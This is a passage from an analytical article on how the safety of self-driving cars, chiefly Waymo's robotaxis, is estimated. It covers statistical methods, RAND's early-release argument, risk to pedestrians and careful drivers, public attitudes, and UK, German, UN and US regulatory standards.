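Researchers can also reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers and replace one of the drivers with a simulated self-driving car. Waymo did this for crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

This approach needs no driverless miles, but it assumes that the simulated car senses and reacts as the real one would, and that the other people involved would have behaved similarly. It also can't reveal failures that only a self-driving car would have, such as the Cruise dragging. If a car would avoid 90 of 100 human crashes but cause 15 of its own, the reconstruction would show a 90% reduction, while the true figure would be 75%.

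A simulation of ordinary traffic can produce new crashes, but if they happened at realistic rates, it would have to cover almost as many miles as cars on the road. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this with importance sampling in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. Their program makes dangerous behavior by other drivers more common than it is in real traffic, then gives each resulting crash less weight to correct for this.

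Suppose a driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the program raises this to one in 10. Each crash that follows a cut-in then counts as a thousandth of a crash. If 100,000 simulated trips produce 50 such crashes, the estimate is 0.05 crashes per 100,000 trips, or one crash per 2 million trips. Without raising the cut-in rate, the program would have to simulate about 100 million trips to produce 50 crashes.

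The estimate is unbiased if the traffic model is right. But if real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the true crash rate from cut-ins is twice the estimate. The method can find unknown failures of the car in the kinds of traffic the model includes, but it can't produce an event the model leaves out, whatever the weights. Estimating deaths also requires a model of how badly each crash would hurt people.

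### Adding other evidence to the miles

Bayesian methods start with a judgment about how dangerous the car is, based on evidence such as simulations and engineering tests, and revise it as the miles accumulate. In a simple version, the car's rate of fatal crashes is either a fifth of the human rate or twice the human rate. Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles are about five times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one, so this result multiplies the odds of the lower rate by about five.

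| Probability of the safer rate before counting the miles | Probability afterward |
|---|---|
| 10% | 35% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 98% |

Someone who had good reason to be 90% sure beforehand can now be very confident, but a skeptic should still have doubts. The method uses evidence that the zero-event bound leaves out, but with so few deaths the answer depends mostly on the starting judgment. It also assumes that this judgment isn't based on the same miles, which would then be counted twice.

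Jang encountered this dependence when estimating crash rates for cities where Waymo had never driven. A standard, deliberately vague starting assumption gave predictions that spanned several orders of magnitude, so Jang chose a narrower one. That choice was reasonable, but some of the precision in the results comes from the assumption rather than the crash data.

### New software and new places

All these methods assume that the software stays the same, but Waymo keeps changing it. At the rate it was driving in spring 2026, the whole fleet would have to run one version for about 16 months to cover 275 million miles. In three months, it would cover about 51 million miles, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 53% chance of driving that far without a fatal crash.

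Developers therefore have to assume that much of the old record applies to the new version. It usually does, probably, because most of the software stays the same. But the August 2025 update introduced the school bus fault by changing how the cars predicted other road users' behavior, according to the recall report (NHTSA, 2025). Jang handles this by giving each city, each software version, and each pairing of the two its own effect on the crash rate. For example, a version trained mainly in Phoenix might do well there and worse on San Francisco's denser streets. Estimating so many effects requires data on many crashes, and there are almost no fatal ones.

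A new type of road raises a similar problem. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, since its cars have driven few miles on freeways. A car at 65 mph has almost seven times as much energy as at 25 mph, so both the number of crashes and the share that are fatal could differ. Some faults also depend on the road. The flooding recall, for example, concerned higher-speed roads (NHTSA, 2026). If a fleet drove its first 10 million freeway miles without a death, those miles alone would show only that its freeway death rate was below 30 per 100 million miles, which is about 27 times the national rate for human drivers.

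Waymo's record is also almost no use to an insurer in a snowy city such as Boston or Denver. To set a price there, the insurer must decide which of Waymo's existing cities the new one resembles. Jang trained a small neural network to judge this, using data on the roads, junctions, land use and numbers of pedestrians in 5,239 small areas across seven cities. The network learned to place areas close together if human drivers had similar crash rates there. Waymo's results in one city then count for more when predicting results in a city that the network places near it. Jang calculates that it would take about twelve cities to detect the benefit over simpler methods, and the crash data cover four.

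Even with twelve cities, the insurer would be assuming that places equally dangerous for people are equally dangerous for the software. That is plausible for a busy junction, where any driver has a lot to keep track of. It is less plausible for snow, because local people may have driven in it for decades, and a robotaxi fleet new to the city may not have that experience.

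## Whether safer on average is safe enough

Waymo's cars have been in too few fatal crashes for a comparison with human drivers. Even if more driving shows that they kill fewer people as well as injuring fewer, regulators would still have to decide whether that is enough. The best-known argument that it is enough comes from another RAND study.

### RAND's case for early release

*The Enemy of Good* (Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, RAND, 2017) compares road deaths under different release policies for self-driving cars. One lets people buy the cars as soon as they are 10% safer than the average human driver. The others wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the futures that the researchers modeled.

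| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than people | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the first future, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and in the long term waiting never saved more lives than early release, though in some it saved about as many. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* puts the gain from early release at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

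Users of the *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) supply their own assumptions about how fast the cars improve, how fast people adopt them, and how much more people then drive. The model calculates the resulting deaths from those assumptions, so its results are not forecasts.

A simplified version of RAND's calculation assumes 40,000 deaths a year without the cars, with adoption and safety both increasing linearly. Early release then saves about 840,000 lives by 2070 and waiting saves about 430,000, a ratio close to RAND's. Only about 57,000 of the 840,000 lives are saved before 2035, while the cars are still improving. Most of the benefit of early release comes from having more of the very safe later cars on the road sooner.

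How safe the cars are at release therefore makes little difference to the total. If they started out 10% more dangerous than people and still became 90% safer by 2035, early release would save about 834,000 lives but cause some 30 extra deaths in the first 18 months. Kalra and Groves don't propose releasing such a car, but doing so would be acceptable if only the long-run total mattered.

### What could change the result

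The argument also assumes that cars improve mainly by driving on public roads. If developers could make a car 90% safer within five years without selling it, and people then adopted it in 30 years instead of 40, the simplified model gives almost the same number of lives saved whether they sell it early or wait. *The Enemy of Good* calls rapid improvement without widespread deployment implausible. Waymo's record makes it seem less implausible, because its cars achieved their low injury rate in 271 million miles, less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year. But Waymo did this with taxis in a few mapped cities, while RAND was considering cars that anyone could buy.

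Learning on public roads also puts people at risk who never agreed to take part. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts at a seminar disagreed about whether it is responsible to remove the safety driver while a company is in effect still testing. Some thought a company had to show that the car could drive without one before selling it. Others saw such demonstrations as marketing and wanted a safety driver for as long as the company was gathering evidence.

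More driving could cancel the safety benefit. RAND's car, which is 10% safer than human drivers, would save no lives overall if it led people to travel 11% farther. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Philip Koopman argues for counting deaths per person instead of per mile, which would include the effect of extra driving.

Kalra told RAND that the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, and that a backlash after one crash could stop the whole industry. So far a backlash has stopped one company, Cruise, which never recovered from the 2023 dragging, while Waymo kept expanding. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded the self-driving company Nuro, and said that this had no influence on the research.

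### Who bears the remaining risk

Total deaths can fall while the risk rises for some people. Suppose human drivers kill 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians, and self-driving cars covering the same distance would kill 15 occupants and 50 pedestrians. Deaths fall from 100 to 65, but pedestrian deaths rise by 25%, and pedestrians get none of the convenience of the ride.

Robotaxis can shift the balance this way without driving any better. Koopman points out in Zipper that an ordinary taxi carries only the driver half the time and the driver and one passenger the other half, while a robotaxi is empty half the time and carries one passenger the other half. He would therefore expect a third as much harm to the people inside. If people inside taxis had made up half of all the injured, total injuries would fall by a third, but pedestrians would be no safer.

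The obvious reply is to count each group separately. People outside Waymo's cars seem to have gained too, since its injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists are both far below the human benchmark. Some ethicists make the safety of people outside the car the main test. Sparrow and Howard argue that self-driving cars should be mandatory once they are safer than average for other road users (cited in Goodall, 2021, *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*).

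Separate counts only work for large groups, though. If 1% of the pedestrians whom human drivers injure use wheelchairs, human drivers would be expected to injure about one wheelchair user over the entire distance in Waymo's record. A self-driving car could be several times as dangerous to wheelchair users as human drivers are, and its crash record wouldn't show it for years. Protecting small groups therefore depends on testing the car's perception directly.

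### Failures that an attentive person would avoid

A driver who runs someone over can't escape liability by pointing to twenty years of careful driving. Koopman holds machines to the same standard and considers a computer driver negligent if an attentive person would have avoided the crash, however good the computer's average safety record is.

Such failures may be typical of self-driving cars. Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's center for transportation technology, told Zipper that about 95% of their crashes and disengagements happen in situations that are routine for people. This is an estimate from an interview, and it doesn't measure how often the cars fail. A fleet could have very few crashes and still have most of them in situations a person would have handled easily.

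Those who think safer on average is safe enough can answer that negligence determines who should pay damages, not whether the cars should be on the road. If a fleet causes 20 deaths where human drivers would have caused 100, banning it would lead to 80 more deaths, even if all 20 resulted from negligence. The company can compensate the victims and keep operating.

This is right about a ban, but a ban is rarely the only alternative. If 5 of the 20 deaths come from a fault that the company could repair, those 5 may look acceptable when we compare the fleet with human drivers, but not when we compare it with the same fleet after the repair. Koopman's standard is most useful here, because a mistake that no attentive person would make is a good sign of a fixable fault. It gives less guidance on hazards that nobody had thought of, where negligence depends on whether the company should have anticipated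 them. Uber should have expected people to cross the road outside crosswalks, but few people would blame engineers for failing to anticipate a road covered in slime eels.

Taking the cars off the road during a repair also puts people at risk. In spring 2026, Waymo's fleet drove about 4 million miles a week and, by the company's figures, had about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If people drove all those miles instead, a week's suspension would lead to about 12 more injury crashes. If a fault causes less harm than that, it makes more sense to suspend service only where the fault poses a risk, as Texas authorities asked Waymo to do around schools.

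### The careful driver's gain

The average human driver is a poor standard for someone who drives well. As Goodall puts it, a car that only matches the average is "somewhere between drunk and sober". He estimated the difference from a study that recorded more than 3,500 volunteers driving their own cars. The data include minor collisions that were never reported to the police.

| Kind of driving | Crashes per million miles | Compared with the average |
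|---|---|---|
| All driving | 20.2 | |
| Sober | 20.1 | 0.5% lower |
| Cautious | 14.8 | 27% lower |
| Attentive | 13.5 | 33% lower |
| Sober, rested, attentive and cautious | 13.5 | 33% lower |
| With a child in the rear seat | 6.7 | 67% lower |

Attention matters far more than sobriety in these crashes, partly because most of them were minor and alcohol plays a much larger part in deaths. The volunteers met all four conditions in only about 19% of their driving, so "careful driver" describes how people drive some of the time more than it describes a type of person.

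Someone who always drove that carefully would have about 35% more crashes after switching to RAND's hypothetical car that is 10% safer than the average driver. A car has to be 33% safer than average to match such a driver, and 67% safer to match people driving with a child in the back. The 68% reduction that IIHS measured for Waymo is well above the first threshold and just above the second, although IIHS counted only crashes that people would report to the police.

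Careful drivers can also benefit without switching to self-driving cars, because a drunk driver who takes a robotaxi is no longer a danger to them. An average improvement is therefore a better argument for allowing the cars than for making everyone use them. Careful drivers are also hard to identify. In Nees's survey of 504 people, which Goodall reviews, 81% rated themselves safer than the median driver.

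### How much safer people say the cars must be

People generally want much more than a small improvement over human drivers. In a Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 American adults, 68% wanted stricter safety standards for self-driving cars than for ordinary ones, and 3% wanted looser ones (Consumer Reports, 2026). Most also supported a "vision test" to show that the cars detect people and objects as well as a human driver does.

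It is harder to say how much safer people want self-driving cars to be. Goodall describes a survey in which Liu and colleagues asked 499 residents of Tianjin, China, what death rate they would accept. Half accepted 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers, but only 0.028 for self-driving cars, which is 86% lower. The rate they accepted for self-driving cars is 98% below the actual US rate. But Liu and colleagues had given them a US rate about four times too low, and the accepted rate is 90% below that.

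Nees asked people how safe a self-driving car must be to be acceptable, on a scale of human drivers from the least safe to the safest. Most chose a point between the 95th and 99th percentiles. Taken literally, that standard may be impossible to meet, because many drivers never crash, so a car in the 99th percentile might never be allowed to crash. The median respondent wanted a car about 9 percentile points safer than their own driving, but most people overrate their driving, so it isn't clear how safe that is.

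People seem more relaxed about the risk in practice than they say they are. Zipper reports that many San Franciscans pay extra to ride in a Waymo instead of a car with a human driver. That is reasonable evidence that riders find the risk acceptable, but it isn't evidence that it is acceptable to the cyclists and pedestrians around them, who had no choice.

### What law and policy require

None of the main legal and policy standards sets a maximum crash rate. They differ in what they would make of a low one.

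| Standard | What it requires | Would a low crash rate be enough? | Evidence about unforeseen conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Safety at least equal to careful and competent human drivers | No, the car must also drive legally | Not specified in the Act |
| German ethics commission, 2017 (advisory) | A positive balance of risks compared with human driving | For that condition, yes | No |
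| UN rules, 2026 | Safety at least equal to a competent and careful human driver, and no unreasonable risk | No, the maker also needs an audited safety case | Indirectly, through hazard analysis and monitoring |
| US defect law | No defect that poses an unreasonable risk | No | Not before release |

The UK's Act requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at ensuring that the cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and that the roads become safer overall. The first aim excludes drunk and reckless drivers from the comparison, while the second is a test of average risk. A car that rarely crashed but kept breaking traffic law could still be refused authorisation.

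The German commission came closest to accepting the argument from average risk. It held that some unavoidable risk need not rule out introducing the cars if they do less harm than human drivers. But it also put the protection of individuals above calculations of total benefit. A reader commenting on *AI vs. Human Drivers* points to the commission's ninth rule, which forbids those who create traffic risks from sacrificing uninvolved people. The rule was written for unavoidable crashes, but the same principle counts against making passengers safer at the expense of pedestrians.

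The newest rules are the UN's, adopted in June (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026) and due to take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that there are two parallel texts. One binds countries that approve vehicles before sale, including Japan and the members of the EU. The other is a model that the United States, China and Canada can each choose whether to adopt.

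Under both, a manufacturer must submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the car poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes a draft requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". This is close to the aim of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and stricter than any requirement based on average safety, but the draft sets no numerical limits.

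The UN rules address unforeseen conditions mostly after a car's release. Manufacturers have to identify hazards in advance, but they must also monitor their cars, report critical events promptly and send regulators safety data every year. The rules assume that a car's software doesn't change its own driving behavior on the road, so the car can't apply a lesson from a new hazard until its software is updated. This approach is consistent with the view of experts in a study by Troubitsyna and colleagues that unknown unknowns are unavoidable. EU approval rules similarly require proof that a system is free of unreasonable risk "in the relevant scenarios", which leaves open how anyone would know that a scenario was relevant before it happened.

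The "competent and careful driver" standard is also imprecise. Consumer Reports objects that comparison with a hypothetical person is not enough without objective criteria, and that a safety case could become mere paperwork without independent review. In May 2026, the UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* proposed that each manufacturer explain how it applies the standard, either by modeling a reference driver or by describing the right behavior, so two companies could meet the same standard by different tests.

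In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA steps in if a defect poses an unreasonable risk. Goodall notes that a vehicle can be defective even if it complies with every performance standard. Waymo filed its school bus recall despite a low overall injury rate and no known collisions from the fault, which shows that a good average gives a company little protection from this process. Because Waymo filed voluntarily, nobody had to rule on whether a low crash rate could make the risk from such a fault reasonable.
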